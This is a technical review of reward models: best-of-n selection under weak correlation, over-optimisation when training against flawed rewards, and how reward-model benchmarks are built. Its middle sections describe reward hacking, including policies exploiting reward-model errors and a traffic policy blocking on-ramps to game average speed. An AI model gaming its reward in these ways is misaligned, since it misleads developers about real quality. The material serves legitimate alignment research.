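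Landesberg also estimates how strong the within-prompt correlation has to be for a given recovery in best-of-4 selection:

| Target recovery | Landesberg's estimate | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

At low correlations, the estimates are higher than the normal model's, and probably too high. Interpolating between the estimates gives a recovery of about 35% at a correlation of 0.27, but GPT-5 achieved only 21% with that correlation. At correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, the two columns together suggest a recovery of roughly 10 to 30%, and many ties could reduce it further.

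### Selecting across prompts

Developers who filter training data often keep the highest-scoring responses from a whole dataset, not the best response to each prompt. Scores from Bradley–Terry training are not comparable across prompts, because adding a constant (the prompt's offset) to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the loss.

Suppose prompt A has responses of quality 4 and 3, and prompt B has responses of quality 2 and 1. A reward model that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1 matches their quality exactly. Adding 5 to both scores for prompt B makes them 7 and 6, but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss or any best-of-2 choice. However, the top half of the four responses by score is now both responses to prompt B, with an average quality of 1.5 instead of 3.5.

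The squared-error loss does constrain the offset. For the responses to one prompt, it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = within-prompt error + (average score − average rating)²

The second part of the loss penalises any offset that moves the average score away from the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this part matters using the HelpSteer reward models described earlier. They trained three versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,239 prompts: one with the full loss, one with the full loss but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part. For each version, they then selected the top-scoring 30% of responses to the held-out prompts. The responses are rated from 0 to 4.

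| Target for the prompt's average | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Shuffled average | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |

Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.81. The version with the highest within-prompt accuracy achieved 39% of this possible improvement, compared with 52% for the version trained on the correct averages. The same pattern appeared with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the correct averages gave better selections in all five training runs at both sizes. Within-prompt accuracy doesn't measure the offset. It differed by less than two percentage points between versions, so better ranking within prompts did not cause the worse selection.

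Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on 6,667 preference pairs, using either the Bradley–Terry loss or the squared error on the underlying ratings. The two kinds of model were about equally good at choosing the best of four responses to each prompt, with a difference of 0.016 rating points that is indistinguishable from zero. When selecting the top 30% across prompts, the squared-error models' selections were rated 0.18 points higher. The squared-error models achieved about 44% of the possible improvement, while the Bradley–Terry models achieved 24%.

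In practice, a trained reward model's offsets are not random, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. They can therefore carry useful information even when the loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six released reward models, three of them trained on preference pairs, and subtracted from each response's score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

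For this kind of selection, the number of responses taken from each prompt mattered far more than how they were ranked within the prompt. Using the ratings to decide how many responses to keep from each prompt, while still following the reward model's order, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate the gains in true quality, because one person rated each response and the calculation treats that person's errors as real differences. A reward model that ranks poorly within prompts could still be useful for filtering a dataset if its scores identify the prompts with good responses.

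Higher-rated data doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In a preliminary experiment, policies trained on data filtered with the original scores and with the adjusted scores won 50 to 51% of comparisons against the starting policy, with no clear difference between them. Selecting across prompts also favours prompts that already get good responses. A developer who wants the policy to improve on hard prompts may do better to keep the best response to each prompt.

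### When a weak reward model is still useful

Best-of-n with a correlation of 0.15 can be worthwhile if generating and scoring responses is cheap and even a small improvement is valuable. In the normal model, the average gain is always positive, and 16 samples give more than 60% of the gain from 256. Gui and colleagues advise pursuing the slow gains from larger n only when samples are cheap. If samples are expensive, the money is probably better spent on improving the reward model.

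A weak reward model can also filter the responses an expert reads. Suppose an expert has time to read four responses to each prompt and always picks the best one. With four random responses, the gain is 1.03 standard deviations. If the four instead come from the top-scoring quarter of a large batch, as scored by a reward model with a correlation of 0.15, the gain is about 1.21. The expert would have to read between five and six random responses to do as well.

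The benefit can disappear when the choice has to meet a strict standard. Viola required the final choice to be within five percentage points of the best policy with 95% probability, and calculated how many real-world trials a robot simulator or similar evaluator could save by narrowing down the candidates first. Seven of the eight evaluators saved between 21% and 100% of the trials. The one with the lowest correlation saved none, although its correlation of 0.45 was well above 0.2.

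Under the normal model, a weak scorer helps little even when it is used only to drop the worst outputs. With a correlation of 0.15, dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of responses removes about 15% of the truly worst tenth, compared with 10% for random dropping. Average quality rises by 0.03 standard deviations.

Selection works much better when the bad outputs are obviously bad. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 on similar responses, yet it almost never scored a deliberately unhelpful response above a normal one. A reward model could likewise rank competent answers poorly but be good at catching refusals, gibberish or answers to the wrong question. Developers couldn't tell this from its correlation on ordinary responses, so they need to test it separately on the kinds of failure they want to remove.

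A reward model with a weak within-prompt correlation can also be useful for comparing two policies' average scores over thousands of prompts, because random errors average out. But a bias towards one policy's style would make that policy look better no matter how many prompts the test included.

Before relying on best-of-n, developers can have people rate the chosen response and a random one for each of a few hundred prompts. If the true correlation is 0.15 and n is 16, about 220 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, assuming the ratings are accurate. Noisy ratings would require more prompts. The result applies only to selection from the policy tested, since further training can shift the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

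## What happens when a language model is trained against a weak reward model?

Training against a reward model with a correlation of 0.15 improves a policy slowly if the pattern of the reward model's errors stays the same. But that pattern usually changes, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those used to measure the correlation. Quality can then level off or fall below where it began. None of the studies below trained a policy against a learned reward model known to have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, so predictions for that range rest mainly on theory and experiments with other kinds of reward.

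### How training differs from selection

Best-of-n selection picks from responses that the starting policy generates. But after enough reinforcement learning, a typical response may be one that the starting policy would almost never produce.

KL divergence puts best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on one scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence for best-of-n in nats as log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. Best-of-16 gives about 1.8 nats, and best-of-60,000 only about 10. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can reach a much higher divergence.

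Testing a reward model on the starting policy's responses may reveal little about how well it scores the responses that training makes common. *CriticHack* (2026) found this problem in a reward model that evaluates robots from images. The model's overall score hid its poor performance on the subset of outputs that optimisation amplified.

### Slow gains when errors are normal

Suppose, as in the best-of-n calculation, that the standardised score z and quality are jointly normal among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, with correlation r, and that quality has standard deviation σ_q.

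For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average score multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(λz), for some number λ, and rescales. With a normal distribution, this moves the average of z from 0 to λ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is λ²/2, so the average score rises by √(2·KL). Quality rises by r·σ_q for each standard deviation of score, which gives

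gain = r · σ_q · √(2 · KL)

The table shows the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| KL (nats) | Average score of the trained policy | Starting responses that score this high | Gain, r = 0.1 | Gain, r = 0.15 | Gain, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 in 260,000 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

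In this model, the gain in quality never declines, but doubling it takes four times the KL divergence. With a perfect reward model, quality improves by one standard deviation at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. The same improvement takes 12.5 nats when the correlation between reward and quality is 0.2, 22 nats when it is 0.15, and 50 nats when it is 0.1.

The reward model's score greatly exaggerates this progress. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the score equals true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. In that case, the share of any rise in the score that reflects real improvement is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which equals r², the square of the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.15, that share is about 2%, so if the average score rises by 10 points, a developer should expect quality to have risen by about 0.2 points.

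The table's third column shows why the formula is unreliable at large distances. At 10 nats, the typical response has a score that only one in 260,000 responses from the starting model would reach. A held-out set of a few thousand responses probably contains none that score this high, so nobody has checked whether the correlation still holds at such scores.

### How a falling correlation produces a decline

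A small flaw in the reward model is enough to turn the slow gain into a loss. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, and that longer responses are slightly better on average but very long ones are worse. Measuring both length (z) and quality in standard deviations, let

quality = 0.15·z − 0.03·(z² − 1) + differences unrelated to length

Among the starting policy's responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.15. After training, the average of z is √(2·KL) and the average of z² − 1 is 2·KL, so

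gain = 0.15·√(2·KL) − 0.06·KL

The gain peaks at 0.19 standard deviations when the KL divergence is about 3 nats. It falls back to zero at 12.5 nats, and at 20 nats the policy is 0.25 standard deviations worse than when it started. Among the policy's own responses, the correlation between reward-model score and quality falls to zero at the peak and is negative after it, so the reward model then tends to give worse responses higher scores.

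A developer would be unlikely to anticipate this, because the squared term accounts for only 0.2% of the variation in quality among the starting responses, and detecting it would take a test with more than 4,000 of them. The same flaw matters more in a weak reward model. If the coefficient on z were 0.6 instead of 0.15, the peak would come at 50 nats with a gain of 3 standard deviations, both sixteen times as large as with 0.15.

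*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this kind of breakdown in five settings, including a traffic simulator and RLHF. In the traffic simulator, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But a policy trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps were stranded. In every setting, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, and training on the proxy without any restraint made the true reward worse.

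In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues treated a large reward model as the true reward and trained the policy against a smaller one. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a KL penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with one raised it to 16.81. They chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

They also prove a lower bound on the improvement that holds whatever form the errors take. It uses another measure of distance, the χ² divergence, which is the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the trained policy's responses, minus one. With both gains in standard deviations,

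gain in quality ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

For the trained policy in the normal model, χ² equals e^(2·KL) − 1. At a correlation of 0.8, the bound stays above zero up to a KL divergence of about 0.9 nats. At 0.15, it stays above zero only up to 0.02 nats and never guarantees an improvement of more than 0.006 standard deviations. A starting correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 therefore guarantees almost no improvement in the worst case, even with very light training.

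### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model eventually reduce best-of-n to random choice, and they can also make the KL penalty useless in training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores of the starting policy's responses have a heavy tail, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If errors in the scores cause the heavy tail, that policy's responses may be no better than the starting policy's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

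Suppose the reward model scores a response from the starting policy above t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by more than 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting policy. If it instead writes responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score still rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Average quality barely changes because nearly all of the responses are the same as before.

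If scores are normally distributed, extreme scores are so rare that raising the average by a given amount by shifting probability onto them takes more KL divergence the higher they are. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the policy, and the improvement is unlimited if quality is unbounded.

Tests of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, gave good evidence that both had light tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The tests also included a direct search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and an average score less than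 0.03 higher. A stronger search might still find extreme scores.

As with best-of-n, light tails are not enough if the errors depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, only responses of middling quality have errors, and these errors are normally distributed with twice the standard deviation of quality. As training pushes the score ever higher, quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

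### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

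The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α describes the rise and β the decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The length example above has exactly this form, with α = 0.21 and β = 0.06. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the second formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

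They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size.

Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the gold reward would rise whenever the score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike the training data. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

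One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a much lower gold reward. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which had a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge. The gold reward model evidently makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures how far the two reward models diverge from each other, not how far either diverges from human judgement.

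A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues did get a small improvement from one. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

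### How far the preference data allows a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found that more training data gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget (the furthest the policy may move, in nats), then the best achievable gain grows roughly as

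√( min( K, log M ) )

The proof treats the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of them are suitable answers to any given prompt. No policy within the budget can gain more than σ·√(2K), the earlier formula with perfect correlation. The data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so by the earlier bound on best-of-n, the gain is at most about √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations. The paper also constructs a dataset and a reward model that achieve a gain within a constant factor of the combined limit, even with noisy labels.

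In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. It compared pairs of responses that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had written to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested these models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimisation.

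For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. With noisy labels, 34% of which differed from the clean ones, the √(log M) line still explained 95 to 96%. But a line in log M fit the smallest reward model about equally well (99.0% with clean labels), because log M and its square root are almost proportional over this range. The results show convincingly that gains grow very slowly with more data, but they provide much less evidence for the square root specifically.

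The advice is to let the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For example, a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons could allow about 2.3 more nats. If p is close to 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 11%. The rule gives the budget's growth but not its starting value, because p is unknown for a real dataset.

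The theory has two limitations that matter for weak reward models. First, it treats responses as independent, so the data gives no information about responses outside it, but a real reward model is useful only if it generalises. Second, the formula describes the best result that M comparisons could support, and a particular reward model may fall far short of it. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is more than 4 standard deviations, but a reward model with a correlation of 0.15 would gain only about 0.64 at a budget of log M (9.2 nats), even if its correlation never fell. The experiments also selected or reweighted fixed samples from the starting policy instead of training a policy.

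### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask what a low test error guarantees about the policy trained afterwards. They measure the policy's shortfall by its regret:

regret = (best achievable reward − the policy's reward) / (best achievable reward − worst possible reward)

A trained policy's regret is the difference in average true reward between the best policy and the trained policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies. If the best policy averages 5, the worst averages 1 and the trained policy averages 4, its regret is 0.25. The reward model's expected test error is the average absolute difference between its score and the true reward, divided by the range of the true reward.

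Their positive result is that if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. The required error is tiny, however. For a single prompt answered once, the guarantee holds if the error is below

(probability of the rarest response) × (maximum regret allowed) / √2

There are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so at least one has a probability of 10^(−470) or less. No developer could measure an error that small, let alone achieve it. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so it can't be relaxed by much.

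The paper's negative result starts from a fixed allowed error, say 0.001. Suppose a certain style of harmful answer makes up 0.0005 of the data. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could give these answers the top score and be exactly right about everything else, and its expected error would still be at most 0.0005. The policy that maximises its score would write only harmful answers. If there are a thousand such styles with no overlap, at least one must make up 0.001 of the data or less, so every possible dataset is unsafe in this sense.

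A KL penalty makes such failures harder but does not rule them out. Suppose the penalty is KL/β with β = 10, a bad response has a starting probability of one in a billion, and all other responses score 0. If the reward model scores the bad response 2.3, the trained policy produces it about 91% of the time. Yet pairs containing it are so rare that the mistake adds only about five billionths to the average Bradley–Terry loss. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF is unsafe by their definition whenever every prompt has a bad response that is rare enough under the starting policy. Their positive result is also weaker with regularisation, because a low enough error ensures only that the trained policy beats the starting policy.

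These worst-case results show that such a reward model could exist, but not that training would produce one. According to Fluri's summary, neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests. The positive result is irrelevant to a reward model with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, because such a model already makes large errors on ordinary responses.

### The nearest measurements to a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2

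Gao and colleagues came close to this range. They trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out of the analysis because their accuracy was near chance. They also found that reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With 2,000, the average held-out loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. If the scores were well calibrated, that loss implies an accuracy of about 55%, or a correlation of about 0.15. Using reward models trained on so little data to pick the best of 1,000 outputs barely raised the gold reward. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 comparisons helped substantially.

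Other researchers have trained policies on deliberately corrupted rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study tasks where each response is right or wrong and the reward is sometimes mistaken. They summarise its quality as

J = (share of right responses rewarded) − (share of wrong responses rewarded)

If half the responses are right and both kinds of mistake are equally common, J equals the correlation between reward and correctness. Reversing 40% of the rewards at random gives a J of 0.2, and reversing 45% gives 0.1.

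They analyse a training method called GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If p is the policy's share of wrong responses, η the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the reward, then in their simplified model p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p² · (1 − p)²

Wrong responses eventually disappear if J is positive, however small, and take over if it is negative. As long as J is positive, random mistakes therefore only slow learning. By the paper's rule of thumb, a J of 0.15 means about seven times as many training steps. When some right answers go unrewarded, the last few errors take even longer to remove, because the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when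 it was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Reversing the results for whole groups of responses up to 20% of the time cost less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than that. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. In a further set of runs, they reversed passes and failures separately:

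| Passes and failures reversed | Remaining signal | Best score on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |
| Before training | – | 0.487 |

The result at 50% shows that much of the improvement had nothing to do with correctness, so the result at 40% is less encouraging for weak reward models than it looks. Plesner and colleagues always penalized responses without a proper code block and never corrupted this penalty. Learning to avoid it could account for about 70% of the total gain. Training with a signal of 0.2 achieved 0.070 of the remaining 0.119, or a little over half. These are best scores from exploratory runs on only 90 test problems, so the exact share is uncertain.

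A more important difference from a learned reward model is that Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so they tended to cancel out over training. A reward model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of response, and the policy can learn to produce more of those responses.

Their experiment with AI judges illustrates the difference. They asked a language model to predict whether each program would pass its tests and used its predictions as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. This looks like over-optimisation, although each judge had only one run. The smaller judge recognised more than 90% of the programs' correct results, so it was probably a much better scorer than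 one with a signal of 0.2, but training against it went worse.

A developer can limit the risk of training against a weak reward model by repeating the human check suggested for best-of-n at intervals during training, comparing the current policy with the starting policy. Under the normal model, with a correlation of 0.15, a developer needs about 350 prompts at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and about 70 at 5 nats, for the same 80% chance of detecting an improvement. If there is no improvement, or less than at the previous check, the correlation has probably fallen.

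## How are evaluation sets for reward models built?

An evaluation set for a reward model consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and labels that identify the better responses. Developers use public sets to compare reward models and private held-out sets to test their own. How a set is built determines which errors it can reveal.

The first public set was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse response. Many pairs came from existing chatbot tests. Others pair correct code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on RewardBench as close to saturation, meaning that the best reward models rank nearly every pair correctly, and notes that the set favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

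Later sets each address some of RewardBench's weaknesses. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts and four responses instead of two. PPE combines votes from Chatbot Arena with answers that a program can check. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) covers 49 kinds of request. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style. Personalized RewardBench and RMGAP test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants.

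| Set | Size | Source of labels | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Varies by domain | 85.0% (2026) |
| PPE, human preferences | 16,038 pairs | Votes | 63.5% (2025) |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses | Checkable answers | 69% of pairs (2024) |
| RMB | 3,197 prompts, over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4 | 73.8% (2024) |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts with six responses | Human checks and automatic tests | 96.0% (2026) |
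| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 pairs | Lists of each user's wishes | About 75% (2026) |
| RMGAP | 1,097 tasks with four responses | Prompts written to suit one response | 70.0% of pairs, 49.3% best-of-4 (2026) |

The RewardBench 2 score comes from *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language model written evaluation instructions. The RM-Bench score comes from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The PPE and RMB figures come from older comparisons, so newer reward models may score higher.

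A high score on one set doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 92.8% on RM-Bench, but it correctly orders only 68% of the pairs in RMGAP and between 67% and 72% in each part of Personalized RewardBench.

### Collecting prompts

The easiest source of prompts is an existing public test. RM-Bench took its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, its mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and its coding tasks from HumanEvalPack. Reusing prompts risks contamination, where test material also appears in training data. If the prompts were in the reward model's preference data, or in the earlier training data of the language model it started from, its score partly measures memorization.

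For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no reward model could have seen. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots and agreed to share through the WildChat project. The researchers sorted the messages by quality and topic, using classifiers and manual inspection. They gathered about 3,000 good prompts across all domains and kept 1,865 after further checks.

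They also made sure that none of the prompts appeared in 20 widely used tests of language models. Suppose the same mathematics problem appears in both a reward-model test and a language-model test. A reward model that has memorised the answer will do well on the first and pick good responses on the second. The reward-model test will then seem to predict real usefulness, even though both results come from memory.

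Previously unreleased prompts are no longer unseen once the evaluation set is public. PPE can address this because Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* points out that researchers can repeat the collection at any time, which would largely remove the effect of leaked data and bring in newer language models.

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it if they try many versions of a reward model and keep the one with the best score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

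The choice of topics also affects which weaknesses an evaluation set can reveal. RMB covers 37 situations in which a user wants help and 12 in which a request could cause harm. The leading reward models did about equally well across the first group but varied widely in the second. On sexual content, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. A single safety score would have hidden these differences. However, RMB averages only about 65 prompts per situation, so the individual scores are rough. All its prompts are in English, so it can't reveal problems in other languages.

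### Generating responses

Zhou and colleagues built RMB with 14 language models, from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, and prioritised pairs of responses from different models. This adds variety, but a reward model can score well by recognising which language model is stronger. As in the PRISM data, that skill helps little when one policy writes every response.

In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs. For chat, Liu and colleagues took a correct response and used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert a factual error into it. For mathematics and code, they sampled several responses and kept one correct and one incorrect.

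One example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model scored the correct explanation 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version that differed only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation false. It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

The exception is a set of 284 harmful requests in the safety part, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. A reward model could again rely on differences between the two models' writing. The best reward model in the original tests scored 96% on safety, 61% on mathematics and 55% on code. Refusals are also easier to recognise than mathematical errors, so the use of different models may not explain much of this gap.

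Errors that language models are told to make can be easier to spot than natural ones. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared responses that models got wrong on their own with responses they had told the models to get subtly wrong. The test was hardest when all the wrong responses were natural, but using only those would have left too few prompts, so they mixed the two kinds. A set made entirely of inserted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model catches natural ones.

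Malik and colleagues also had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from the language model they were built on higher than other reward models did. A test with responses from only one family of language models would favour reward models from that family, so RewardBench 2 takes its responses from 20 language models.

It is sometimes better to take all the responses to a prompt from the same language model, as RewardBench 2 does with the four responses to each prompt in its section on following precise instructions. If the responses came from different models, a poor response that followed the instruction might be compared with an excellent one that didn't, and it would be unclear which should rank higher.

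PPE's correctness part comes closest to best-of-n selection. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote all 32 responses, so the right and wrong answers come from the same model and the errors are natural. But all four models date from 2024, so the test can't show how a reward model handles the mistakes of newer language models.

### Labelling the responses

For PPE's human-preference part, the researchers sampled 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons so that 20 language models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew the final 16,038 pairs at random. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. Votes reflect what users like, even when users miss errors. If a voter prefers a fluent answer with a hidden mistake, a reward model that notices the mistake and prefers the other answer is marked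 wrong.

PPE's correctness part compares each response with a known answer or runs its code against tests, so style can't influence the label. This method only works for tasks with checkable answers, and it gives every correct response the same label, even a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning.

The researchers generally dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses correct, to reduce lucky guesses and avoid very easy prompts. With 32 responses per prompt, this keeps prompts with 4 to 28 correct responses. It also removes the hardest prompts, so the set can't test whether a reward model can find a single right answer among 32, which is when best-of-n would help most.

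A language model can label responses to any kind of prompt. For each prompt in RMB, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then scored each response on a five-point scale. In a check on 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's choice about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched GPT-4's labels on 84% of RMB's helpfulness pairs, which is more often than people did. Individual human judgements are noisy, which may explain part of the difference, and the human check was small. Still, a high score on RMB may partly reflect preferences that language models share with each other but not with people.

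RewardBench 2 uses a different method in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse responses | How the researchers set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | The answer is wrong | Majority answer from language models, then a manual check |
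| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The label follows from how they made the response |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | Manual check |

These labels are more objective than votes, but they reveal little about which of two correct, relevant answers a person would prefer. Responses marked as accurate in the factuality part can also contain errors that both language models missed.

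### Pairs, best-of-4 and larger pools

A random scorer gets 50% on pairs but only 25% when it has to pick the best of four, which leaves more room to tell reward models apart. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, though the newer prompts also contributed.

Best-of-4 accuracy can't be calculated from pairwise accuracy alone. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ordered 70% of RMGAP's pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time. If the three comparisons behind each pick were independent, it would have picked correctly only 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. The actual figure is higher because all three comparisons include the same preferred response, which tends to win all of them when its score is high.

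The RMB benchmark includes pairs and lists of responses. Each list has one better response and at least two worse ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the better one highest. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a reward model that writes out its reasoning got 79% of RMB's safety and coding pairs right, but only 65% of the lists.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, uses an even stricter measure. A group of reports counts as correct only if the reward model puts all of them in the right order. With four reports, random guessing succeeds one time in 24.

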